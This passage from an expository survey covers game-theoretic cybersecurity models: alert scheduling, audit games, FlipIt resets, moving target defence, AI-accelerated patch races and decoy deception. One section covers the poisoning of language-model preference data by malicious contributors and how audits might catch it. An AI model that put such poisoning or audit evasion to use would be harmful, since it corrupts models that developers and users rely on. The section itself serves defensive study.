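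The intruder chooses a system to attack and a method. Each method raises alerts of different severity with known probabilities. In one example, a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a system with traffic, raises a high-level alert 80% of the time, a medium one 15% of the time and a low one 5% of the time. These figures add up to 100%, so the attack always raises an alert in this example.

Turning the averages into a real work schedule causes the same problem as at airport screening. If an analyst needs 0.4 of a shift for each alert of one type, division gives 2.5 alerts per shift. But she can finish only two, so no mixture of daily assignments averages 2.5. She might use the remaining fifth of the shift for a shorter investigation. If alerts of a second type take 0.2 of a shift each, she could fill the shift with two of the first type and one of the second, one and three, or none and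 five.

Finding the best schedule is NP-hard even with one analyst. The algorithm gives each analyst a whole-number limit for each type of alert, searches for good sets of limits and then randomises among the resulting plans. A faster version considers only limits close to the ideal averages. In tests, its solutions were less than 1% worse than those of the full search, and it ran up to 100 times as fast.

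Schlenker and colleagues compared this version with simpler policies in games with 20 systems, five attack methods, ten analysts and randomly generated losses between 1 and 10. With four types of alert, this version's average loss was 7.52, compared with 9.09 when analysts investigated the most important alerts first and 9.65 when they chose at random. As in ARMOR's simulations, the researchers scored the winning policy with the same model that they used to produce it.

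One doubtful assumption is that the number of alerts is fixed and known to both sides. An intruder may be able to trigger false alarms. If he raised the number of depot alerts in the example from 30 to 60, the defender's expected loss would rise from 5.0 to about 5.5, even if she noticed and adjusted the analyst's work.

### Audits with a chosen punishment

An employee who misuses legitimate access may not raise any alarm. Hospital staff need to open patients' records, for instance, but some also look up celebrities or neighbours. Hospitals can audit the access log afterwards and choose how severely to punish violations.

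The 2013 model by Blocki and colleagues adds this choice to a security game. The auditor inspects target t with probability $p_t$ and sets a punishment x between 0 and 1, which applies to any violation that she finds. If the employee chooses target t, the two sides expect

$$U_D=p_t\,U_D^a(t)+(1-p_t)\,U_D^u(t)-ax$$

$$U_A=p_t\,\bigl(U_A^a(t)-x\bigr)+(1-p_t)\,U_A^u(t)$$

where the superscripts a and u stand for "audited" and "unaudited". The term ax is the cost of severity, and the organisation pays it whether or not anyone breaks the rules. Harsh penalties can make a workplace fearful and less productive. Without this cost, the organisation would simply choose the maximum punishment.

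Suppose a hospital can audit one of two records, a celebrity's or an ordinary patient's. An employee can leak either record or neither. He gains 0.8 from leaking the celebrity's record and 0.2 from leaking the ordinary patient's if the hospital doesn't audit the record he leaks, and gains nothing if it does. The hospital loses 0.5 if its own audit finds a celebrity leak and 1 if outsiders find it. For an ordinary leak, the losses are 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. Let a be 0.2, and suppose the employee breaks ties in the hospital's favour.

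| Punishment x | Chance of auditing the celebrity's record | Employee's choice | Hospital's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Leak the ordinary record | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | Leak the ordinary record | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | Behave | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | Behave | 0.12 |

A mild punishment leaves the hospital worse off than none, because it burdens the hospital without deterring him. At a punishment level of 0.4, one audit is just enough to deter both leaks, and anything harsher adds to the burden without further benefit. A hospital that raised the punishment in small steps might give up before it reached the best level.

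This pattern also makes the problem hard to compute. For any fixed punishment, the auditor can solve an ordinary linear programme for each target, but she can't find the best punishment by repeatedly adjusting it in whichever direction improves the result. Blocki and colleagues' algorithm gets as close as desired to the optimum in polynomial time. An exact answer may be impossible to write out in full, because the best punishment can be an irrational number. For example, if the employee gained 0.6 from the celebrity leak instead of 0.8, the lowest punishment that deterred both leaks would be √0.12.

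*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some records, such as managers who audit only their own staff. It also allows a different punishment for each target. If only two auditors can check a certain group of five records, the audit probabilities for those records can add up to at most 2. Blocki and colleagues proved that a workable schedule exists if this condition holds for every group of auditors. The number of groups can be enormous, but is manageable in common cases, such as management hierarchies and separate teams for finance and privacy. Using these conditions made their calculations up to three times as fast for audit games and more than 100 times as fast for related security games.

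Both models have a single violator. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many agents with different interests, who send reports that the auditor may check. It points out that in security games the cost of inspection doesn't grow with the number of attackers. A patrol costs the same however many smugglers there are, whereas an auditor's work grows with the number of suspicious reports.

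### Auditing AI training and evaluation

Kim and colleagues propose using security games to allocate limited oversight of AI systems. They cover three stages in the development and use of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

In training, developers often ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. A malicious contributor can submit false preferences to change the model's behaviour. The targets are pieces of data or the people who supply them, and the defender decides which to audit. In evaluation, the targets are areas of use such as medicine, law and coding, and the resources are human experts and weaker AI models that look for failures. In deployment, the defender decides which model should handle which task, given that some models are more reliable but cost more.

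The proposal has a clear advantage over a fixed filter, because an attacker who learns what the filter catches can design data to pass it. Kim and colleagues accept that the attacker won't know the whole audit policy, but they consider it cautious to assume that he does, because a policy that withstands partial leaks will probably also work in easier conditions. This reasoning is safest in zero-sum games. In other games, such as the four-target game, an attacker who slightly misjudges the coverage can do more harm than one who knows it exactly.

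The standard game also fits poisoned data poorly because poisoned examples work in combination. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough to affect a model, even as the model and its training data grew. If a developer audits a random 1% of the data and recognises every poisoned example she sees, she has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250, but on average she removes only two or three. The audit protects the model only if one discovery leads her to the rest, for instance because they came from the same contributor. It may therefore be better to audit contributors than single examples.

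Kim and colleagues present no experiments and no payoff table for any of the three stages. To build one for the training stage, a developer would need to know how much harm each piece of corrupted data causes. Kim and colleagues suggest estimating this with influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Noise, collusion among contributors and changing data would make these estimates less reliable. For evaluation, the developer would need to compare the harm from rare disasters and frequent small errors, and to know what each kind of reviewer tends to miss. For deployment, she would have to learn the risks of each model while people were already using it.

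How much accuracy this requires depends on the game. Suppose one reviewer can check either medicine or coding, and an undetected failure causes a loss of 10 in medicine and 2 in coding. Levelling gives medicine 83% of the reviewer's time. If the true loss in medicine is only 4, the right share is 67%, and the worst-case loss is 1.67 instead of 1.33. An estimate wrong by a factor of 2.5 raises the worst-case loss by a quarter. In the four-target game, which isn't zero-sum, an error of only 1% did far more damage.

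### Simulations and missing information

The evidence for these models comes almost entirely from mathematics and simulation. Durkota and colleagues used realistic network layouts with partly random numbers, Schlenker and colleagues used random games based on a military scenario, and Blocki and colleagues measured computing time. None of these studies tested whether its method helped an organisation stop more attacks.

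In a 2015 review, Sinha and colleagues describe a physical security trial in which a game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare evaders over 21 days of patrols on the Los Angeles Metro than a random schedule supplemented by up-to-date human intelligence. They report no comparable trial for computer networks, and say that researchers choose cybersecurity models mainly by intuition because they lack data to validate the choice.

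Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, examined 80 technical papers. To their knowledge, organisations scarcely use game theory in practice. They found that the models always gave at least partial guidance, but largely left out the most important uncertainties, which concern who the attacker is, what he wants and what he can do. Computing an equilibrium usually requires this information. Many models also assume fixed conditions and include no method for updating the defender's figures as the network changes.

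The criticism applies unevenly to the work described here. Collins and colleagues excluded privacy, so their sample didn't cover audit games like those Blocki and colleagues designed for hospitals. A zero-sum model, such as the one for alerts, also doesn't require the defender to estimate what the intruder wants, because her guarantee holds whatever his goal is. She does need to know what he can do and how likely her analysts are to notice an attack, and an unknown flaw or an attack that raises no alert undermines the guarantee.

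Collins and colleagues recommend building models around information that defenders already have, such as noisy alerts and standard severity scores for software flaws. Attack graphs already use some of this information. A security team could test an alert policy more easily than police can test a patrol schedule. It could plant several hundred harmless test attacks, randomly assign shifts to the old or new policy, and count how many attacks analysts found under each. This would measure detection directly, but it would take a skilled red team to show how real intruders might adapt.

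## Contests over time: stealthy takeover, moving defences and patching

The games for alerts and audits treat an attack as a single event that the defender either catches or misses, but many intruders get in unnoticed and stay. Suppose a company checks a server once a month and always finds and removes any intruder. A single-attack game would count every attack as caught, even though an intruder who breaks in on a random day controls the server for half a month on average and can break in again the day after the check. The damage depends on how long he stays, so the defender has to decide when to act as well as where.

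### FlipIt

Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) introduced the standard model of this contest in *FlipIt*. Most of them worked at the security company RSA, which, as *FlipThem* notes, had suffered a successful targeted attack in 2011.

Two players compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can seize it at any moment, at a fixed cost. The attacker's move might be a break-in, and the defender's might be a password reset or a clean reinstallation. Whoever moved last has control. Neither player sees the other's moves, and the only way to find out who had control is to move, so a player may incur the cost of a move while already in control.

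Each player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. If player i controls the resource for a fraction $\gamma_i$ of the time and moves $\alpha_i$ times a day at a cost of $k_i$ days of control per move, the benefit is

$$\beta_i=\gamma_i-k_i\alpha_i$$

Suppose both sides move at regular intervals, each starting at a random time that the other doesn't know. The defender moves every $\delta_d$ days and the attacker every $\delta_a$ days, and she is at least as fast as he is. He then moves at most once between two of her resets, with probability $\delta_d/\delta_a$. His move is equally likely to come at any point in that interval, so on average he keeps the resource for half of it:

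$$\text{attacker's share}=\frac{\delta_d}{\delta_a}\times\frac12=\frac{\alpha_a}{2\alpha_d}$$

If the defender resets every 4 days and the attacker takes over every 8, he moves in half the intervals between her resets and holds the resource for an average of 2 days out of 4 in each of those. He therefore controls it a quarter of the time. If he moves more often than she does, the same argument shows that her share of the time in control is half the ratio of her rate to his.

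In this example, each takeover wins him 2 days of control on average. He should attack more often if a takeover costs him less than that, and stop if it costs more. At a cost of exactly 2 days, he breaks even. If a reset costs the defender 1 day of control, these intervals of 4 and 8 days are the Nash equilibrium. Her benefit is 1 − ¼ − ¼ = ½, and his is 0. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the player with the higher cost per move always gets 0 in the equilibrium of this periodic game.

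Commitment helps the defender here too. If the attacker can learn her rate before he starts, she should reset slightly more often than once every 4 days. Each takeover then brings him a net loss, so he gives up, and her benefit rises to almost ¾.

In general, she can drive him out by resetting at intervals shorter than $2k_a$. This uses a share $k_d/(2k_a)$ of the resource's value, so it isn't worth doing if a reset costs more than twice as much as a takeover. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend finding ways to lower the cost of resets. They see particular promise in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a company can rebuild from a clean copy.

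### Regular or random resets

If neither side learns anything during the game, moving at regular intervals is better than any other pattern with independent random gaps and the same average rate. Random gaps include some long ones, and the attacker's moves are more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

But the random starting time protects the defender only until the attacker discovers it. A password thief can easily do this by repeatedly testing whether the stolen password still works. Once he knows that resets come every 4 days, he can move just after each one, like the mugger who waits for a uniformed officer to leave. The defender has no similar test, because resetting a password doesn't reveal whether anyone had stolen it.

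She can prevent this by making a reset equally likely in every hour, however long ago the last one was. The gaps between resets then follow an exponential distribution, and knowing the time of the last reset doesn't help him predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that his best reply is to move at regular intervals, ignoring what he has learned. If she resets λ times a day on average and he moves every δ days, his share is

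$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda\delta}}{\lambda\delta}$$

The table gives the attacker's share of control when the defender resets every 4 days on average.

| | Takeover every 8 days | Takeover every 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular resets, attacker doesn't know when** | 25% | 50% |
| **Regular resets, attacker knows when** | 50% | almost 100% |
| **Random resets** | 43% | 63% |

Random resets give up some control to an uninformed attacker, but they stop a well-informed one from holding the resource nearly all the time. In experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better still by waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting the random wait, which avoids two resets in quick succession.

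Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the model to password policies, encryption key changes, virtual machines and cloud service audits. The model has also become one of the two main approaches to persistent intruders, and 26 of the 80 papers that Collins and colleagues reviewed are about it.

*FlipThem* extends the game to several resources. The attacker needs to control all of them in one version and only one in the other. Suppose there are two servers, and on each the defender moves every 4 days and the attacker every 8, with independent starting times. The attacker then controls both servers 1/16 of the time and at least one of them 7/16 of the time. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes later versions that limit how often players can move or give each resource a different cost, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the periodic game.

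*Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) studies a game in which the attacker can see the defender's moves and both sides have limited budgets. In that model, defending at regular intervals and making independently timed attacks are best responses to each other, so a defender whose moves are visible doesn't always need to randomise their timing. The paper also considers a defender who announces her strategy first, and gives an algorithm that finds a strategy as close as desired to the best one she could announce.

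FlipIt models attackers who want lasting control, such as spies reading a company's email, much better than it models a thief who needs one hour to copy a database. Reducing the thief's share of time in control from 25% to 5% achieves little if he still gets that hour.

### Moving target defence

A reset returns a system to its earlier state, so an attacker can often use the same method again. In moving target defence, the defender keeps changing the system's configuration, such as its network addresses or operating system, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Collins and colleagues note that researchers often model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker knows the probability of each configuration but not which one is running.

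Suppose a company can run its website on system A or system B. Each day, an attacker prepares an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for one of them. The company loses 10 from a successful attack on A and 5 from one on B, and an exploit for the wrong system does nothing. If the company always uses B, it loses 5 a day. If it uses A with probability 1/3 each day, either exploit causes the same expected loss of 3.33.

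The museum guard lost nothing by changing galleries, but changing a computer system takes work and may interrupt service. If the company draws a system afresh each day, it changes systems on 4/9 of days. If each change adds 1 to its loss, its average daily loss rises to 3.78.

It could switch less often and still use A a third of the time, for example by moving from A to B with probability 0.2 each day and from B to A with probability 0.1. This saves money, but an attacker who finds out which system ran yesterday can usually guess today's.

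| Plan | Daily loss if the attacker knows only the long-run shares | Daily loss if he also knows yesterday's system |
|---|---|---|
| **Always B** | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| **Fresh draw each day** | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| **Slow switching** | 3.47 | 5.80 |

Slow switching is the best of these plans against the less informed attacker, but it is worse than never switching against the better informed one.

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a way to find the best plan when today's choice affects tomorrow's position. The game moves between states, which here record yesterday's system. In each state s, both players choose an action, and their choices determine the immediate payoff R and the probability P of each next state. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. In the zero-sum case with a fixed number of rounds, the value of each state satisfies

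$$V(s)=\operatorname{val}\Bigl[R(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')\Bigr]$$

Here "val" means the value of the ordinary zero-sum game whose payoff table contains the bracketed sum for each pair of actions a and b. An analyst starts with the last round, which has no future rounds to consider, and works backwards.

If the attacker knows yesterday's system, the website company does best in the long run by making a fresh random draw each day when a switch costs less than 3.75, and by staying with B otherwise. Real systems have many more states, since a state may have to record every machine's configuration and what the attacker has learned about it.

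The attacker may also need time to find his way into each new configuration. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* combines this idea with FlipIt. The attacker has to search again after every change, and the defender learns whether he succeeded only when she next moves. If his search takes 5 days on average, with an exponential distribution, and she changes the configuration every 4 days, he has control 31% of the time. If she changes it every 2 days, this falls to 18%.

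If configurations A and B contain the same faulty component, one exploit works on both, and switching between them only adds overhead.

### An intruder who is already inside

FlipIt gives the attacker the whole resource in a single move. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, consider an intruder who already has a foothold in a network and has to reach a valuable asset by moving through an attack graph. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is like a Markov game with only one player. It describes the attacker's choices once the defence is in place.)

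The defender doesn't know where the intruder is, so she treats every location short of the target as equally likely. She returns at random times to place a fixed number of detectors, and he moves only while she is away. A detector always catches him if he reaches its location. The defender's system then secures that location, for instance by removing his hidden access, and he falls back to the previous one.

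If he takes λ steps per unit of time on average and she returns $\lambda_D$ times, the next event is always one of his steps with probability $\lambda/(\lambda+\lambda_D)$. He therefore completes at least n steps before she returns with probability

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_D}\right)^n$$

In the experiments, the attacker moved twice as often as the defender returned. He had a 44% chance of completing a two-step route before she returned, but only a 13% chance of completing a five-step route.

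Kouam and Rass compare an attacker who sees exactly where the detectors are, one who knows nothing about their positions, and one who has uncertain beliefs about them that the defender can influence. In all three cases, the defender chooses one definite placement, because Kouam and Rass consider random placements hard to carry out in practice.

This differs from the standard security game and can hurt the defender. In the paper's six-node example, the attacker can reach the target through B or through C, each with probability 0.80, or by a longer route with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. If he sees it at B, he goes through C, so he succeeds with probability 0.80 wherever she puts it. If she could choose between B and C by tossing a coin and hide the result, his best chance would fall to 0.40.

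They tested the method on attack graphs for two robots and a web application. The table gives the attacker's probability of success against five detectors in the two larger cases.

| | MiR100, a mobile industrial robot | Unguard, a deliberately insecure web application |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of the graph** | 16 nodes, 24 links | 33 nodes, 57 links |
| **Optimised placement** | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| **Detectors on the shortest routes** | 0.167 | 0.275 |

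The robot's graph has few alternative routes, and one node lies on many of them. The best placement was the same whatever the attacker knew. Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, so when the defender blocks one route, the attacker can take another. The best placement there depended on what the attacker knew. One good position was a database on two of the four lines.

These results are probably optimistic, because they assume that detectors never miss. But they also assume that the defender learns nothing from one visit to the next, which makes her task harder than it might be in practice. Each probability covers only one period between visits, so an attacker who started again in every period with a 9% chance of success would have a 61% chance of reaching the target within ten periods. Against the shortest-route defence on Unguard, his chance over ten periods would be 96%.

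### Patching as a race

Removing an intruder doesn't fix the software flaw that let him in. The defender also needs a patch, which corrects the flaw. The developer has to find the flaw, then write, test and release the patch, and users then have to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once the patch is out, he can also compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed.

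Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the developer privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing it. This gives defenders a head start as long as attackers don't find the flaw themselves. AI models that can search for flaws make it more likely that attackers will.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask when an AI developer should release such a model. In their three-player game, the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks of early access to give defenders. It can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from everyone.

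The defender and the attacker then play a zero-sum Markov game of 48 weekly rounds. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's AI model, except that releasing a tested patch always succeeds. Each week, a working exploit does damage equal to the share of computers without the patch. That share falls steadily to zero over the nine weeks after the patch is released, a period based on industry data. The developer's payoff is the defender's payoff minus a penalty for every week of delay.

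#### Why equal access can favour the attacker

Installing a patch takes 9 weeks in this model, however good the AI is. If a patch comes out 4 weeks before an exploit is ready, some computers are exposed to attack for 5 weeks. If AI halves the time both sides need, the patch comes out only 2 weeks before the exploit, and some computers are exposed for 7 weeks.

Landolt and colleagues put more emphasis on the number of steps the defender has to complete. That number alone does not make equal speed-ups harmful. If the exploit had come 4 weeks before the patch, halving both times would have reduced the exposure from 13 weeks to 11.

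The same model also helps one side more than the other. The table shows the estimated weekly chance of completing each step with an older model and a recent one, and the average times these chances imply. The times exclude the possibility that the attacker learns from the patch.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Find the flaw (either side)** | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| **Write an exploit** | 0.04 | 0.26 |
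| **Write a patch** | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| **Test a patch** | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| **Average time to a working exploit** | 39 weeks | 7 weeks |
| **Average time to a released patch** | 35 weeks | 10 weeks |

On average, the patch comes before the exploit with the older model but after it with the newer one. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's payoff barely rose, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in place.

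#### What early access achieves

If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, her payoff rises to −9.47 and the attack frequency falls to 0.26. The developer's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks of early access when there are two flaws to patch, and 12 weeks when there is one. With two flaws, the 24 weeks improve the defender's payoff by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, and the penalty for the delay is 1.20.

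Anthropic, the developer of both Claude models, ran a programme of this kind called Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous model. This is good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but it doesn't show how much faster users install the fixes.

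#### How much the 80–95% figure depends on its inputs

For each of four steps from one AI model to the next, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of success rates and solved the game for each set. Early access was the best choice in 87%, 85%, 80% and 95% of the draws. Because these are simulations, the percentages are not the probability that early access would work in the real world.

The language model GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from benchmark results while playing five imaginary experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The spread among the five answers set the range of the draws. Because the answers all came from one model, they are likely to share the same mistakes, so the true uncertainty may be much larger.

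The simulations also held the cost of delay at 0.05 a week. Landolt and colleagues had no data for this cost, and chose a value from the range in which a limited period of early access is best. If this cost is high enough, immediate release is better.

The estimates determine how much early access helps the defender and whether the benefit exceeds the assumed cost, but they matter much less to whether it helps at all. In a zero-sum game like this one, a better model can't hurt her because she can always imitate a slower one by sometimes doing nothing. Slowing the attacker can't hurt her either. This reasoning assumes that attackers have no access to the new model or to a rival developer's equivalent, and the game leaves out competition between developers.

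Weekly rounds may also be too long. idw's *Running with the Red Queen* (2026) quotes Landolt as saying that the time from a flaw's disclosure to an attack fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. In the game, an attacker with Mythos Preview takes more than three weeks on average to turn a released patch into an exploit. These are different measures, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the recommended number of weeks.

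### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a widely used programming language for websites. In October 2026, its developers issued emergency patches for two critical flaws that let an attacker run his own code on a server without logging in.

On 20 October, eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) reported that the developers had warned of two critical flaws in PHP, both with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. The patches came out the next day. By then, according to Kelly (2026) in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, someone had published a working exploit, and security agencies were telling organisations to install the patches at once or take their systems offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) notes that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. Arghire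 (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reported that several security companies had also seen attempts before the patches.

The race continued after the patches were released, because operators still had to install them. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had installed. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a single installation rate represents all of this work, and better AI models do not increase that rate.

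The first patches also did not fully solve the problem. Two days after their release, another serious flaw became public. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that it would not get an emergency patch, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, still described the fix as forthcoming on 19 November, almost four weeks later. That day, PHP's developers released patches for seven critical flaws. The game assumes that every released patch works, but according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, one of the seven flaws remained because an October fix had been incomplete.

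Website owners could also close the site until they had installed the patch, an option the game leaves out. Suppose an online shop earns $2,000 an hour and would lose $1 million in a break-in. It should close if it thinks the chance of a break-in is above 0.2% an hour.

The PHP case also differs from the game in *The Oracle's Gambit* because a working exploit was public before the patches arrived. In the game, the attacker has to write an exploit himself or work one out from the released patch, so a weaker AI model slows him down. Anyone could copy the PHP exploit, whichever model they had. Giving defenders early access to a better model can't delay attackers who can copy a working exploit.

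## Deception: decoys, signals and hidden defences

An attacker with a working exploit still has to decide where to use it, and a defender can try to mislead him. In the standard game, the museum publishes the guard's odds and hides only each evening's draw. It can also hide the odds, or give false or partial information, for instance by hanging a copy of the painting or putting up a sign about a guard who may not be there.

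Hiding the odds is the least reliable of these. In a zero-sum game it helps only if the attacker guesses wrongly, and in other games it can hurt, because a defence can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. False or partial information can help more. The defender knows the result of the draw as well as the odds, but in the standard game she doesn't use the result. If she also commits to a rule for what to reveal, she may do better than the standard commitment allows, and she needn't do worse, because she can always choose to reveal nothing.

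### How often a warning can be false

In an example from Cooney, Wang and colleagues, a sign warning of speed checks ahead may slow drivers down even when there are no police. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (2015), Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues calculated how often such a warning can be false before attackers ignore it.

Suppose four air marshals protect ten equally important flights, so each flight has a marshal 40% of the time. An attack on a protected flight gives the defender 1 and the attacker −1. An attack on an unprotected flight gives the defender −2 and the attacker 1. If the attacker gives up, both get 0. Without warnings, the attacker expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from attacking, so he attacks. The defender then expects 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8.

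Now suppose the captain always announces a marshal when there is one on board, and sometimes when there isn't. The attacker knows this rule. He has already boarded, so he can only attack or give up. The best rule for the defender produces these results in 100 flights:

| | Marshal on board | No marshal |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement** | 40 | 40 |
| **No announcement** | 0 | 20 |

After an announcement, the chance of a marshal is one half, so the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 0. If he breaks ties in the defender's favour, he does not attack. He attacks only on the 20 flights with no announcement, which improves the defender's average payoff from −0.8 to −0.4.

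The defender is bluffing on two thirds of the unprotected flights. In general, if the coverage probability is c, the largest share she can bluff on is

$$b=\frac{-c\,U_a^c}{(1-c)\,U_a^u}$$

or all of them if this exceeds 1. If she bluffed on 45 of the 60 unprotected flights, an attack after an announcement would be worth about 0.06 to him. He would attack every time, and she would be back at −0.8. Complete honesty would be worse still. He would attack all 60 unprotected flights and no others, and she would get −1.2.

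The defender also has to keep to her rule. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) describes signalling games, in which a sender with private information chooses a message that the receiver can't verify. If the defender could choose her message freely on each flight, she would always want to announce a marshal when there was none, so the attacker would have no reason to believe her.

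Xu and colleagues proved that signalling strictly helps at a given target exactly when

$$U_a\,\bigl(U_d^c\,U_a^u-U_a^c\,U_d^u\bigr)<0$$

where $U_a$ is the attacker's expected payoff from attacking without a signal. In a zero-sum game the bracket is zero, so signalling never helps. It works by avoiding outcomes that are bad for both sides, and under the best rule the attacker does no worse than before. In the example he still averages 0.2.

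The condition also applies to hidden defences. Suppose 60 of every 100 flights have a marshal, and the defender gets 2 for catching an attacker and −1 for a successful attack. The attacker's payoffs are unchanged, so he stays away and both sides get 0. If she announces only 20 of the 60 marshals, the other 80 flights are 40 protected and 40 unprotected. He is now willing to attack the unannounced flights, and she averages 0.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 across all flights.

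The model assumes that the attacker sees the signal at only one target. An attacker who could check several flights before choosing would look for one with no signal.

### How valuable a honeypot should look

A honeypot, or decoy machine, wastes an intruder's time and records what he does. In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012) ask how valuable a honeypot should look. In their zero-sum game, the intruder sees the apparent value of every machine and attacks one. He gets its value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot. He knows how many honeypots there are and what mix of real servers to expect.

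In the smallest version, there is one real server, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot. Without the honeypot, the intruder would average 1.5. The defender does best by making the honeypot look as though it is worth the same as the real server. The intruder then always has to guess, and his average falls to 0.75. The more obvious plan, making the honeypot always look as though it is worth 2, is less effective if the intruder knows about it. He attacks the 1 when he sees a 1 and a 2, and guesses when he sees two 2s, getting 1 on average in both cases.

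Píbil and colleagues also solved games with five real servers, four levels of value and up to five honeypots. When the defender made every honeypot look as valuable as possible, adding more after the first brought almost no benefit. The optimal plan mixed the disguises, and the intruder's payoff then fell significantly as the number of honeypots grew. This plan rarely imitated the least valuable servers, but it used the less valuable disguises more often when there were more honeypots.

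The model assumes a fixed number of honeypots, but simple arithmetic can help a defender decide when to stop adding them. If an attacker can't tell five real servers from the honeypots, the first honeypot lowers the chance that an attack hits a real server from 100% to 83%, while the fifth lowers it only from 56% to 50%. Another honeypot is worth adding only if it costs less than the loss it prevents.

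An intruder may probe a machine to check whether it is fake. Píbil and colleagues allowed three probes, each of which correctly identified a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. In the two-machine example, one probe raises the intruder's chance of choosing the real server from 50% to 80%. If the honeypot still copies the server, his average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.2. In the larger games, the defender used the most valuable disguise more often when the intruder could probe.

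*Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisy and Pibil, 2015) describes both games and a third based on attack graphs. The defender can also change the real machines so that the decoys stand out less. *Concealing Cyber-Decoys* models a defender who can pay to alter features of both real machines and decoys.

### Disguising real machines

Intruders usually scan a network to find out what software each machine runs, and the defender can make machines give false answers. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) models this as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses how each machine appears, and the attacker picks an appearance and attacks a random machine with that appearance.

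In one example, three machines are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the attacker, and there are two possible appearances, A and B. The first machine can only look like A and the second only like B, but the worthless third machine can look like either.

| Worthless machine looks like | Average value of A | Average value of B | Attacker who knows the plan gets | Attacker who always chooses B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
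| **A** | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Against an attacker who knows the plan, the defender should make the worthless machine look like A. If she could make all three machines look the same, he would get their average value, 5.33. No plan can do better against him, because at least one group of machines that look alike must have an average value at least that high.

The defender chooses a single fixed plan here, because administrators rarely change their networks. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but a method that disguises machines one at a time, repeated over 1,000 random orders, came within 3.4% of the optimum in tests with 15 machines. Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) later questioned the assumptions that the game is zero-sum and that the defender knows a naive attacker's preferences.

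### Whether deception survives being known

Deception can still work when the attacker knows about it. In the air marshal and honeypot games, he knows the defender's policy, including how often the defender bluffs. The defender only needs to hide whether a particular warning is false or which machine is the honeypot. Even in the three-machine game, an attacker who knows the plan gets 6, when he could have had 10 without any disguises.

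The objection is right about tricks designed for a naive attacker. If the defender expects him to choose B and makes the worthless machine look like B, she loses 3 if she is right and 10 if he knows the plan. With the safer plan, she loses 6 in both cases. The riskier plan has a lower expected loss only if the chance that he knows it is below 3/7, or about 43%. In random networks, Schlenker and colleagues found that each kind of plan generally did much better against the attacker it was designed for.

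A fixed disguise also gives an intruder time to work out which machine is which. Once he has done so, the draw is no longer secret and the theory's guarantee no longer applies.

### Experiments with people

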